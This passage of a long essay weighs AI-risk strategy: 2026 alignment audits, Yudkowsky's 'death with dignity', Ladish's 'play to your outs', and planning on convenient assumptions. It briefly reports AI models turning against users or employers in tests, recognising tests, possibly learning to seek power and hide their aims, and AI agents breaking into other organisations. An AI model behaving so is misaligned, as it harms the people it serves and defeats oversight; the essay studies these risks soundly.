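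Karnofsky's range doesn't fully answer fatalism, because odds of 50% may only mean that the outcome is settled and we don't know which way. One of Leake's readers also suspected that people choose moderate probabilities because nobody ostracises them for saying 70%. That is a fair warning against assuming that moderate estimates are reasonable. But Karnofsky has specific reasons for avoiding the extremes, and a confident fatalist would need to show that all of his hopes fail or that none is needed.

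### What the evidence of 2026 suggests

In January, Leike reported results from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges what happened. Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved as well. Simple measures worked well. For example, after Anthropic added some training examples to discourage models from turning against their users or employers, that behaviour fell to almost nothing in its tests. These results favour the easier end of the scale, although Leike calls the audits "very imperfect" and admits that the models sometimes recognise a test.

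The essay also contains evidence that the problem is hard. Leike's team spent much of 2025 trying to supervise AI on difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress. He thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, many current methods will no longer work the same way. He hopes to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as people are and more trustworthy, and then let it solve the harder problem. A reader pointed out that many copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human research groups catch each other's errors because they make different ones.

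*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives a similar account, based on its author's intuitions. More capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but alignment hasn't improved enough to match the higher stakes. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents later that year support this view.

The Anthropic researcher's own estimates suggest that such evidence may settle little. In early 2024, the researcher gave a 5–10% chance that training a model only to predict text would produce a catastrophic problem, and by late 2025 had lowered it to 1–5%. The researcher's main worry, given a 20–25% chance, was that rewarding an AI for long projects, such as running a business for profit, would teach it to seek power and hide its aims. Developers had done little training of that kind by late 2025, so the good results were almost no evidence about that danger.

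### When failures create political will

Difficulty and coordination may be related, though the sums so far have treated them as unrelated. If alignment is hard, AI systems will probably cause more accidents, which frighten people. After the Hugging Face hack, Kokotajlo lowered his odds of racing and slightly raised his odds of Plan A. An essay on OpenAI's website calls for "extreme caution" and promises that the company will hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary.

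Suppose the chance of coordination is 2% if alignment is easy, 10% if it's of medium difficulty and 18% if it's hard, instead of 10% in every case. The chance of survival in the hard world then rises from 3.9% to 6.2%. That is still low, but it's an increase of more than half in a world where technical work alone can barely change the outcome.

This link can also make coordination look much less useful than it is. With the three difficulties equally likely, 60% of the coordinated worlds are now hard ones. The average chance of survival is about 53% in coordinated worlds and 46% in uncoordinated ones, a difference of only 6 or 7 points. But coordination still adds 27 points on average across the three levels of difficulty. Hospital patients likewise die more often than people at home, mostly because they were ill to begin with. Estimates of a treaty's value should therefore compare worlds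 of equal difficulty.

Failures create political will only if people can see them, and Wentworth's hard worlds are dangerous because the failures are hidden. An AI that hid its faults well would cause no alarm until it was too late. A harder problem could then even make coordination less likely, because good test results would reassure everyone.

Researchers can work on this without waiting for an accident. They can deliberately build small AIs with a particular fault, called model organisms, and study how the fault arises and whether tests detect it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* proposes doing this next for the power-seeking that AIs might learn from long projects. It argues that even if the experiments don't lead to a solution, they are critical for convincing the rest of the world that the hard problems are real.

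## Dying with dignity

Yudkowsky doubted that such evidence would save anyone. In a LessWrong post of April 2022, he imagined someone at DeepMind, Google's AI company, using methods like Chris Olah's to look inside a newly trained system. They find signs that it may be planning to deceive its makers, and they warn their managers. The managers ask what to do, and nobody knows, because spotting a dangerous plan doesn't tell you how to build a system that won't have one. The managers continue the project, reasoning that the warning might be mistaken, that rivals are close behind, and that if the pessimists are right, nobody can do anything anyway.

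### A goal for people who expect to lose

Yudkowsky argued that humanity had almost no chance of survival. MIRI hadn't solved alignment, and he expected everyone else's methods to fail or arrive too late. He didn't think persuasion would be enough either. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

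People who think survival is very unlikely may find it hard to keep working. A tiny chance of survival is on the flat part of the logistic success curve, where doubling it only takes it, in Yudkowsky's rounded figures, "from 0% to 0%". Someone who raised the chance from 0.01% to 0.02% might well feel that the work had been pointless.

He suggests that they stop aiming for survival, at least emotionally, and try to help humanity die with more dignity. He measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, whether the odds started at 1 to 1,000 or 1 to 1.

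For example, he considers it more dignified if the managers hear a serious warning and find plausible excuses to ignore it than if nobody ever looked inside the system. It is more dignified still if the leading companies actually stop and a less careful one carries on. He also takes some pride in MIRI's failed research, because alignment might have been easy enough to solve with one serious attempt, and without MIRI nobody would have found out. In each example, humanity comes a little closer to surviving in the more dignified history.

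### What Yudkowsky does not recommend

Yudkowsky says that accepting death wouldn't raise the odds of survival, although "dying with dignity" sounds like advice to accept it. He admits that he works less hard than he used to. He burned himself out to some degree when survival seemed about 50% likely, because effort matters most at those odds, and he thinks nobody can work that intensely all the time.

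He also advises against panic. He says people who need to break down should do it in private or with a trusted friend, because running through the streets would lead others to associate the belief with people who can't control themselves.

Nobody should lie to keep the public calm, or exaggerate how much hope there is to attract money. Suppose a research group has told its supporters for five years that all is well and then needs their help. It would have to convince them both that the danger is real and that it has stopped lying. Yudkowsky thinks that if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from what they said, and they couldn't cooperate even with each other.

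He says much the same about other breaches of ethics. He won't do anything extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and he doesn't believe any such act would. He equally rejects the argument that we should bet everything on a clever scheme because everyone is doomed otherwise.

### Being ready for an unexpected hope

Yudkowsky's remaining hope is that he is wrong about something important, in a way that makes the problem easier. He sometimes calls this a miracle, meaning a pleasant surprise that his model of the world didn't predict. People could use it only if they already had the skills, organisations and honest habits of thought it required.

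As an example of the preparation he wanted, he said in a discussion published in November 2021 that he hoped to find trustworthy people who could run sizeable machine-learning projects without publishing the results. He thought almost any lucky discovery might need such a team, and as far as he knew, none existed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that someone discovers a much easier way to align AI, and that preparation would raise the field's chance of using the discovery in time from 10% to 50%. Preparation then adds 0.8 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, eight times as much as doubling a 0.1% chance of survival would.

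He warns people not to count on it. When an engineer misunderstands rockets, the rocket usually explodes earlier than expected and hardly ever flies perfectly on half the fuel. He also doesn't expect fear to make people vastly more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations, but those pauses lasted only weeks, so they count only slightly against his prediction.

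### How much of it was a joke

Yudkowsky published the post on 1 April, with a title announcing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. He answers "Why, of course!" and calls the post a preview of what he might have to say if things became that desperate. When the reader asks which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true and let nothing else influence them. Some real readers were still unsure whether he was joking.

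A colleague at MIRI then clarified, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that only the title and the reassuring answer were jokes. Yudkowsky was sincere in his pessimism and in suggesting that people who shared it try thinking in terms of dignity. He used 0% to mean a very small chance rather than none.

The colleague added that MIRI hadn't given up on reducing the risk and didn't require its researchers to share this outlook. Of the five who had answered a survey about a year earlier, three put the chance of failure at 66–70%, and the other two at 96% and 98%. The staff weren't unanimous, then, though five answers are too few to show what everyone at MIRI thought. One bit would raise humanity's chances by about 16 percentage points if they started at 30%, but by only about 2 points if they started at 2%. Ordinary hope might therefore be enough to motivate someone who holds the higher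 estimate.

In 2014, Soares reportedly gave a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate of humanity's chances rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some of the key people impressed him, and later fell again.

### Bits and percentage points

Raising the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 gains one bit and adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival. Raising them from 1:1 to 2:1 also gains one bit, but adds 16.7 percentage points.

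Even so, bits can help people with different levels of pessimism compare their estimates of progress. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose plans Yudkowsky dismisses in the post, disagreed with most of its factual claims but liked the unit. He imagined a great research success that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano's gain would be ten times as large as Yudkowsky's in percentage points, but in bits the gains would be similar, at about 1.2 and 1.0. The two could therefore nearly agree on how much the research had helped, despite disagreeing about how much danger remained.

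Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 cuts the possible combinations to a tenth, whether the lock has three dials or ten.

Bits also add up across projects, while percentage points don't. Suppose ten projects each double the odds of survival, starting from 1:1,000. Together they raise the chance of survival to about 51%. If one failed, the chance would be about 34%, so each project adds nearly 17 percentage points, provided the other nine succeed. On its own, the same project would add only about 0.1 points. How much a bit raises the chance of survival therefore depends on how many more bits other people are likely to supply, and Yudkowsky expected only a few.

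Within one world, measuring survival in probability or log-odds doesn't change which option is best. If one project would bring the chance of survival to 3% and another would bring it to 2%, the first also has the higher log-odds. The same is true when comparing plans whose overall chances of survival have already been worked out.

### Averaging across uncertain worlds

The choice of unit matters when someone averages log-odds over the worlds they might be in. The calculation below is independent and uses invented figures, and Yudkowsky's post contains no such calculation.

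Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1% chance of survival and the other with a 50% chance. One project would gain two bits in the first world, quadrupling the odds of survival there. Another would gain one bit in the second world, doubling the odds. Each project affects only one world.

| | Two bits in the 0.1% world | One bit in the 50% world |
|---|---|---|
| Survival chance there afterwards | 0.4% | 66.7% |
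| Gain in average log-odds | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Gain in total chance of survival | 0.15 points | 8.3 points |
| Gain in log-odds of the total | 0.01 bits | 0.58 bits |

The first project scores twice as high on the average, but the second raises the probability of survival about 56 times as much. If the engineer compared worlds by the bits she could gain in them, she might spend her year where it would do almost no good.

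The last row avoids this mistake by calculating the total chance of survival before converting it to log-odds. Yudkowsky defines dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, a single figure for the whole species. The last row is therefore the natural reading of his definition, and nothing in the post commits him to the average.

A commenter had raised the same problem under the post, comparing a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble equally likely to leave a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble is better, because its overall chance is 0.55%, but its average log-odds are lower. The commenter pointed out that someone who judged by average log-odds might even avoid learning the truth. If you knew only that the chance was 0.55%, finding out whether it was really 0.1% or 1% would lower your log-odds by 0.8 bits on average, although the facts would not have changed.

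In his reply, Yudkowsky rules out the average as a final goal. He said people should play for the absolute probability of survival over the long term, and try to gain bits only in the short term, while that probability is still near the bottom of the curve. By his analogy, a gambler who expects more good bets later should refuse one with a 51% chance of doubling all his money and a 49% chance of losing it, because he couldn't make the later bets if he went bankrupt. For the same reason, people with poor odds should look for modest gains that later work can build on.

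His own habits fit this reply. He worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely and eased off when it seemed much lower. Someone who valued every bit equally would have had no reason to do that.

Another commenter pointed out that a pessimist who cares about the probability of survival should also work on the possibility that the pessimism is wrong. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the chance of survival is 0.1% and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 50%. Doubling the odds of survival in the likely case raises the overall chance by about 0.10 percentage points, while doubling them in the unlikely case raises it by 0.17, even though that case is ninety-nine times less probable.

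### Whether dignity motivates people

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary of Yudkowsky's idea, lists three ways to keep working when nothing you do is likely to succeed. You can change your psychology so that long odds don't discourage you, which is ideal but very hard. You can persuade yourself that the odds are better than they are. Or you can change your goal, as Yudkowsky proposes.

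The summary gives a good reason to prefer a new goal to false hope. Beliefs are connected, so a person who pretends that alignment will be solved soon may also misjudge which research to fund or how closely to watch a new model. A new goal needn't affect those judgements, but it can still lead to poor choices if it differs too much from the old one, as averaged log-odds would.

Many readers disliked the phrase itself. Jeffrey Ladish complains in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that it "centers dying", and that his search for it first turned up results about terminally ill patients ending their lives. He would rather people looked for ways they could still win. A LessWrong commenter called the phrase emotionally "tantamount to giving up". The commenter didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a good future and, if humanity survived, didn't want to look back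 on having settled for less. Another commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the odds unchanged but probably encourage more people.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more detailed objection in 2022. He accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument and disputed only the advice about motivation. In his example, your mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault, and you aren't a burglar. You could look for dignified plans, which would help only if someone had installed the door badly, or you could look for a plan that gets her out, while remembering that you will probably fail. Turner thinks the second search is more likely to succeed and also more likely to turn up the dignified plans.

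Turner supports this with an older Yudkowsky essay about people who only want to have tried. Someone whose goal is to *try* to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket and feel satisfied. Turner fears that people who pursue dignity will likewise stop looking too soon. He also denies that grim beliefs have to make anyone miserable. If only ten years were left, he would want people to spend them making friends, building good institutions and training researchers, so that a late breakthrough in alignment theory wouldn't fail for lack of people to develop it.

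By Yudkowsky's definition, the plan most likely to free the mother is also the most dignified, so he and Turner rank plans identically. Turner's objection is a prediction that people are worse at searching for plans when told to aim for a consolation prize. The prediction is plausible, but he offers it mainly as a description of how his own mind works. One reader warned him of the opposite danger, that people determined to win may forget how little of the situation they can see.

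Turner also claims that good plans for a probably doomed world look much like good plans for a hopeful one, since both require skill, money and organisation. That is true of general preparation but less true of a specific choice such as the engineer's, because her inspection devices would help only if governments reached an agreement.

Readers' accounts of their own reactions varied just as much. One said the post had brought them to tears. Several others said it had convinced them to work on alignment, since they could no longer assume that the experts would manage. Commenters aren't a fair sample of readers, so we can't tell which reaction was more common. A colleague of Yudkowsky's sensibly advised people to try several ways of thinking and keep whichever worked for them.

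Some people may not need a substitute goal. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, which credits Greenblatt with the idea, argues that the expected value of trying is enormous even if humanity is probably doomed. With about eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points saves about eight million lives on average, not counting future generations. This is a strong reason to keep working, but it may not move the people Yudkowsky was writing for, who can do the same calculation and still feel that a 0.2% chance of survival is no better than a 0.1% chance.

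The best defence of dignity is that people can recognise it more easily than a tiny change in risk. Nobody can measure whether an action has raised humanity's chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point, but it's much easier to see whether a company listened to a warning or a researcher told the truth about a failed experiment. Yudkowsky claims that people who follow their intuitive sense of what is dignified usually reach the same answer as they would by careful calculation, and reach it faster.

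One critic wrote that nature judges people by results, and that they should break a moral rule for a gain of even about one in 100,000. A defender of the post replied that people usually misjudge gains that small, and often mistake a harm for a benefit. The reply is convincing for the dramatic and unethical acts that worried Yudkowsky, because their side effects could easily be larger than the hoped-for gain.

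But a sense of dignity can also mislead people. A public resignation may look noble but change nothing, while months of dull work on the wording of a safety standard might prevent an accident. Dignity seems most useful for ruling out lies and reckless acts. To choose between two honest projects, people still need to estimate how much each would help.

### Yudkowsky and Soares since 2022

Yudkowsky wrote in the post that the problem wasn't mainly political, but MIRI later put policy ahead of research. He and Soares published a book in 2025 arguing that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. MIRI has since pointed to the book and the publicity around it as some evidence that it can succeed at unfamiliar work.

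Yudkowsky and Soares are still very pessimistic about anyone building superintelligence safely, but they now publicly warn about what will happen if nobody stops it. A halt that bound every developer would address Yudkowsky's old worry that a less careful company would take over from those that held back. Soares thinks a full shutdown has some chance of working.

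## Playing to your outs

Soares's hope for a shutdown is a long shot, and card players have worked out when it makes sense to stake everything on one. In games such as *Magic: The Gathering*, an out is a card or event that would still let a losing player win. A player who plays to her outs picks the move that will win if an out turns up, even though one probably won't.

### Two winning cards in thirty

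Suppose a player is losing, has 30 cards left in her deck and will draw one more. She holds a spell that does damage. If she cautiously uses it to kill one of her opponent's creatures, she will survive a little longer, but the opponent will have too much life left for any card she could draw to win the game. If she aims the spell at the opponent instead, she will be defenceless, but either of two cards in her deck would then win.

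The risky play wins 2 times in 30, or about 6.7% of the time, and the cautious play never wins, so the risky play is right even though it usually fails.

In a real game, a cautious play usually has some chance of winning, but it may need even more luck than playing to the outs. If it gave the player a second draw but she then needed both winning cards in a row, she would win only about 0.23% of the time.

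In *Playing From Behind*, Davis describes a famous play from a 2006 professional tournament in Honolulu. Craig Jones was losing a semi-final and held a damage spell called Char. He fired it at his opponent instead of at a creature, which left him with one point of life and one card that could save him. More than nine times in ten he would have lost on the next turn, but he drew the card. Davis thinks the play would have been correct even if he hadn't. The cautious play would have won only if Jones had drawn another damage spell to stay alive, then a good creature, while his opponent drew nothing useful for several turns.

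Wizards of the Coast (2015), the company that publishes *Magic*, gives a general argument for playing this way. The player loses without the out however she plays, and she is more likely to win with it if she has prepared. Preparing therefore can't hurt her chances, so she should play as though she were certain to draw the card, even if she doubts that she will.

### What makes the risky play right

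The argument depends on four conditions:

- The player knows her outs, because she knows which cards are in her deck.
- She can count their odds.
- Losing badly costs her no more than losing narrowly.
- She alone decides how to play her cards.

If any of these conditions fails, the cautious play may be better. Suppose the player has overlooked three other cards that would win the game after the cautious play. The cautious play would then win 10% of the time, and the gamble only 6.7%. Or suppose a win is worth £100 and a bad loss costs £10 more than a narrow one. The gamble then gains her £6.67 on average but costs her £9.33. If she shared her cards with a partner who was playing for a different out, each might use up a card the other needed.

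Counting can also show that a player should give up. Star City Games' *Winning Games You've Lost* describes a deck containing only land and a spell that does three points of damage. The opponent has eight life and will win in two turns. Even with perfect luck the player needs three more draws, so she has no outs and should concede. Nobody can check all of humanity's remaining options in this way, so a pessimist about AI can't prove that the game is lost.

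### A different attitude to the same aim

Jeffrey Ladish applied the idea to AI in April 2022, after a friend mentioned the *Magic* strategy in a conversation about Yudkowsky's post. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he accepts Yudkowsky's aim of raising the log-odds of survival and says they recommend the same strategy, but he wants to change the attitude. A good player who is far behind knows she will probably lose but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. Ladish therefore thinks people can stay hopeful without deceiving themselves about the odds.

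Ladish admits that the world is much more complicated than a card game, so nobody can just wait for a particular card. Playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time searching for them, whether they are alignment methods that might work, extremely talented researchers, or policies that would slow the race. Ladish told one reader that he didn't currently know of any outs. He was working on things that an out might require and hoping that someone would find a good one.

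Playing to your outs could easily turn into wishful thinking. Ladish warns against relying on "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely assumptions that people adopt because their plans would work if the assumptions were true. He contrasts them with things that *have* to go right for humanity to survive. He expects any successful plan to need several such things, and thinks it is reasonable to choose one and start working on it, even if the others probably won't be ready in time.

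The card player's argument helps explain the difference. Suppose someone assumes alignment is easy and spends a year on work that is useful only if it is. If alignment is hard, humanity might still survive by some other route, but her work won't have helped. Suppose instead that she builds something every successful plan needs. If the rest of the plan fails, humanity would have lost with or without it. She has given up the chance to work on another necessary part, but she hasn't neglected a different route to survival.

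Few projects strictly pass this test. Governments may need the engineer's inspection devices for a deal, but humanity could survive without them if alignment were easy enough for a company to solve while racing. It makes more sense to treat the test as a matter of degree and prefer work that many plans would need.

### Outs that nobody has noticed

In the replies to Ladish's post, Joe_Collman objected that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, unlike *Magic* players, don't know their outs. What looks like an out may not be one, and the outs people can think of may be only a small share of those that exist. Someone who plays for a known out could easily ruin other outs without noticing. He suggested that anyone who adopts the slogan should first imagine someone screaming at them repeatedly that they will never know all their outs.

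For example, a government might decide that sabotaging Chinese data centres was its best way to gain time. The attack could also destroy any chance of a deal with China. If the government had never seriously considered a deal, it wouldn't count this as a loss.

Another reader pointed out that one of your outs may be that the next few turns go better than you expect. In that case, ordinary good play will usually beat a gamble. Karnofsky argues along these lines in his case for success without dignity. Anyone who agrees with him should be reluctant to damage ordinary safety work for a long shot.

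The same reader concluded that if the advice is really to learn more about the position, people should say so and drop the slogan. Ladish replied that looking for outs is no harder than looking for ways to increase dignity. He expects that in most futures where humanity wins, some people will have found outs and played to them. He may be right, but his prediction doesn't help anyone decide which outs to look for.

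The slogan is still a useful reminder to ask what would have to happen for humanity to win. A researcher who can't connect her project to any answer should probably change projects. *Midgame Week*, a set of lessons for players of the online card game Hearthstone, recommends asking a similar question every turn, because players instinctively make safe moves that only keep them alive a little longer.

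Staying alive longer is more valuable in AI strategy because people can use the time to search for outs, but they do have to use it. *FAQ*, an August 2026 LessWrong post about genetically enhancing human intelligence, compares a pause in AI development to bailing out a leaking boat, which will eventually sink unless the crew also patches the hull. If there is only one lasting solution, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

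*FAQ* favours helping parents have much cleverer children, who might solve alignment or find a way to keep a ban in force. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that dangerous AI arrives, if it hasn't already. Saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50 would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points. At 10% a year, the reduction would be about one point.

Those sums assume that cleverer people would save the world. A member of the *AI 2040* team doubts it is that simple, because many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very clever and are racing anyway. Enhanced people might just race faster, so enhancement could turn out not to be an out at all.

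Wizards of the Coast advises a losing player who can't list her outs to make the game more complicated, for instance by keeping more creatures on the table, so that something unexpected might happen. This is sensible in a game where she can't do worse than lose, but it would be reckless to make relations between nuclear powers more chaotic for the same reason.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, suggests a safer approach it calls "creating space for miracles". Like Yudkowsky's readiness for a miracle, this means being prepared for good luck without counting on it. The essay also advises against acting without consulting others.

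### Uncertain odds and costly failures

A player needs to know the odds only when she can choose between ways to win. If she has just one, she should try it whether her deck contains one copy of the card she needs or four. People working on AI nearly always have a choice, and their estimates of the odds vary greatly. Greenblatt, for example, is much more hopeful about a full race than Kokotajlo, and a gamble that ruined ordinary safety work would do far more harm if Greenblatt is right.

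One of Ladish's readers thought the most promising plans were more like tidying up a computer program when you don't know where the bugs are than like preparing to draw a particular card. A programmer can tidy up code without estimating the chance that any one line is wrong. Likewise, a company can keep better records of its AI agents' actions without first deciding which kind of failure is most likely.

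Another difference is that in many games the worst win is better than the best defeat. A commenter doubted that this is true in life. A drastic measure might be worth a lot of suffering if it raised the chance of survival by two percentage points, but perhaps not if it raised the chance by only 0.02 points. Someone whose only goal is to win if possible may take the best available out without asking whether it is good enough to justify the suffering.

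If we count only people alive today, raising humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points saves 160 million lives on average, and raising it by 0.02 points saves 1.6 million. A measure that killed ten million people would then be justified in the first case but not in the second. Someone who also counted future generations could justify almost any sacrifice for 0.02 points. But nobody can reliably estimate such a small effect, and the deaths might be far more certain than the benefit.

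Ladish answers that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that playing to your outs doesn't give anyone permission to carry out bad plans. The commenter had seen this answer and didn't think it was enough. When every plan has a tiny chance of success, the plans with the best chance could still be violent, even if most violent plans are unlikely to work. So people still need to weigh the harm a plan would do against its chance of success.

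Failure can also make later success less likely. The card player loses nothing when her gamble fails, because she would have lost the game anyway. But if AI safety researchers lost the public's trust through a reckless scheme, they would find it harder to use a better opportunity five years later.

### A hundred people with a hundred plans

The player in the example decides alone. One commenter imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership and expected that they would often work against each other. One might try to win Chinese officials' trust while another campaigned for a cyberattack on Chinese laboratories. The commenter also thought the slogan gave "the illusion of having a strategy" without directing attention anywhere useful.

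People can also neglect an out even when they aren't working against each other. *FAQ* points out that if everyone correctly believes one field is the most important, they may all join it, because no one has a full list of who is working on what. It asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on speeding up human intelligence enhancement. A single player directing everyone would probably move some people to the smaller field. That is a reason to check what others are doing before choosing an out, although a field may be small because most people have good reasons to avoid it.

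Joe_Collman had a more serious worry about many people following Ladish's advice. Plans that do enormous damage are much easier to find than plans that solve the problem, so a few people with dangerous plans could do more harm than many people with good plans do good. Suppose the advice leads 98 readers to do something useful and two to do something harmful. If each harmful plan does fifty times as much harm as a useful plan does good, the advice has made things slightly worse.

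Ladish agreed that the concern was legitimate, but replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is only partly reassuring, because the attack still killed more than a dozen people, though far fewer than the cult might have hoped. Even a failed attack by someone worried about AI could discredit everyone else who shared the worry.

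Ladish also thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of everyone's plans had damaged their motivation. Ladish was fairly confident that thinking about outs helped people like him, but not that it would help people in general.

Readers disagreed about that too. One preferred Yudkowsky's attitude because people who had already faced the likelihood of death would be calmer if a lucky chance came at the last moment. Another thought people could use both attitudes. They could mourn first, which would make them less tempted to deceive themselves or act unethically, and then think about outs in their daily work. This seems sensible, since someone who has accepted the odds is less likely to mistake a comfortable assumption for an out.

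### Political will as an out

The LessWrong commenter who wants to prepare now for a surge of political will considers such a surge an out. He thinks the situation is so bad that we should put most of our energy into unlikely futures in which we get lucky, and that a surge is one of the most likely kinds of luck. But a surge would help only if people had a plan ready that could save them.

This only partly meets the card player's first condition. People can describe the event they are waiting for, but they don't know what they would have to do with it. The commenter thinks Plan A would waste the opportunity because it makes AI research public. Someone might discover a method so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on ordinary hardware, and then controls on large data centres wouldn't stop it. He would restrict knowledge of advanced methods to researchers with security clearance and punish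 leaks severely.

A member of the Plan A team replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. Another reader argued that if the American and Chinese governments both knew a very efficient method, either could secretly break the deal and run the AI itself. So the same surge of political will might save humanity under one plan and fail under another, and the people preparing for it disagree about which plan would succeed.

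Nobody can calculate the odds of a surge in political will either. *AI 2040*'s estimates for Plan A measure the chance of a deal, and political will could rise sharply without producing one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research says an AI disaster might act as a "warning shot" and create broad support for a short pause. But it cautions that there may be no such warning before a catastrophe, so governments might have to act without one.

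Preparation does best on the third condition. If political will never rises, the engineer will have spent a year on devices nobody uses, but she will have done little harm. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made a similar case to a Canadian parliamentary committee, as openparliament.ca records. He said the political will for an agreement to stop advancing frontier AI doesn't exist yet, but countries should build the ability to make and enforce one so that they have the option.

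Governments can also do some of the work more easily before a crisis. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that governments are under less pressure then and can agree on a framework without immediately providing money or settling the most disputed questions, such as enforcement.

Some preparations are riskier. A government could use new legal powers over AI companies to seize control of the technology. And if campaigners tried to create the surge of political will by exaggerating an accident, people might not believe them when a real warning came. The argument that a failed attempt does little harm applies to building inspection devices, but not to everything that might make political will more likely or more useful.

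The fourth condition fails, since governments, companies and researchers will all make their own decisions. But different plans need some of the same preparations. A full shutdown, Plan A and the commenter's system of secret research would all need inspectors and a way to find large collections of chips. The engineer can work on those before anyone decides whether the research should be public, although governments would have to decide that before carrying out Plan A or the commenter's system.

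## Planning as if a convenient assumption were true

The engineer's inspection devices will be useful only if governments eventually want inspections. If she thinks humanity will lose control of AI unless governments want them, she might decide to ignore every future in which they never do, because nothing she does could help there. People defend many AI plans this way, and Yudkowsky often complains about it. The LessWrong writer Raemon describes the habit in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024). When someone questions an assumption in a plan, the planner replies that we're doomed if it's false, so we might as well assume it's true.

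The argument has three steps:

1. If assumption X is false, humanity is lost whatever we do.
2. So our choice matters only if X is true.
3. So we should plan as if X were true.

X might be that governments will want inspections, that alignment is easy, or that one clever scheme will work.

### Why some worlds can be ignored

Part of the argument is sound. Suppose X has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, humanity's chance of survival is 30% under one plan and 25% under another. If it is false, the chance is 3% under both. The overall chance of survival is then 5.7% under the first plan and 5.2% under the second. (These figures, and any below without a named source, are invented.)

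The gap of 0.5 percentage points is just the 5-point gap in the world where X is true, multiplied by 10%. The 3% has dropped out. In symbols, let *p* be the probability of X, *a* and *b* the chances of survival under the two plans if X is true, and *c* the chance under either plan if it's false:

[*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*] − [*pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*] = *p*(*a* − *b*)

So the plan that is better if X is true is also better overall, even if X is very unlikely. Decision theorists call this kind of rule the sure-thing principle. It holds even when survival is likely without X. If that chance were 90% instead of 3%, the gap between the plans would still be 0.5 points, because both would still give the same result when X is false.

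The rule only ranks the plans. It doesn't make X more likely, and the total chance of survival under the better plan is 5.7%, not 30%. The engineer also still has to consider *p*. If X had a 1% chance instead of 10%, choosing the better plan would gain only 0.05 percentage points, and she might do more good with a project unrelated to X.

### Harm where the assumption is false

Few real plans affect only the world they are designed for. Suppose a plan raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points in a world with a 10% probability and lowers it by 1 point in the remaining 90%. Weighted by probability, the plan gains 0.5 points and loses 0.9, so it lowers the overall chance of survival by 0.4 points, even though it would look excellent to anyone who considered only the 10% world.

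A pessimist might answer that if X is false, there is hardly any chance of survival to lose. If that chance is below about 0.56%, even reducing it to zero would lower the overall chance of survival by less than the 0.5 points gained. Above that level, the plan might do more harm than good, so the planner has to estimate its side effects. The pessimist's argument therefore depends on being nearly certain of doom if X is false.

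Most of the people whose estimates appear above aren't that certain. Even Kokotajlo gives a full race a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover. According to a Lawfare review, the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is unproven because the risk of extinction depends on three open questions.

Even a harmless plan can be the wrong choice, because it takes time that could go to something better. A different project that did nothing in the 10% world would be a better use of the year if it added more than 0.56 percentage points to the chance of survival everywhere else. It would have to multiply that chance by about 1.29 if the chance is now 2%, and by more than six if it is 0.1%. The losing card player could ignore such alternatives because no other play could win.

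*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript from September 2021, includes an example of a plan with side effects. One participant asked whether it was hopeless to try to make the public so afraid of AI research that every project became harder to run. Yudkowsky doubted that a delay of three months, or even two years, would be worth the lost goodwill. He said that if someone discovered how to align AI, people might be too frightened to let any project use the discovery. Officials might also conclude that the government had to build AGI first. A participant replied that this might happen but was far from certain, and that public hostility had probably delayed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Neither could put numbers on the risks, but both considered what the plan would do if it went wrong.

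Yudkowsky thinks clever schemes of this sort are usually harmful, partly because the people who invent them tend to answer every objection with "otherwise we're all doomed" and so don't learn about the side effects that the objections describe. His April 2022 post gives no examples, but the explanation is plausible.

He also expects the benefits to be smaller than they look. If a scheme in this field seemed sure to work, even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and if it seemed 40% likely to work, he would give it no chance. He can't have measured those discounts, but if the 5-point gain were really 2.5 points, the plan would be sure to come out ahead only if survival elsewhere was below about 0.28%.

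### Assumptions that pile up

Yudkowsky's second complaint is that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say they would be doomed if it were true, so they may as well assume it isn't.

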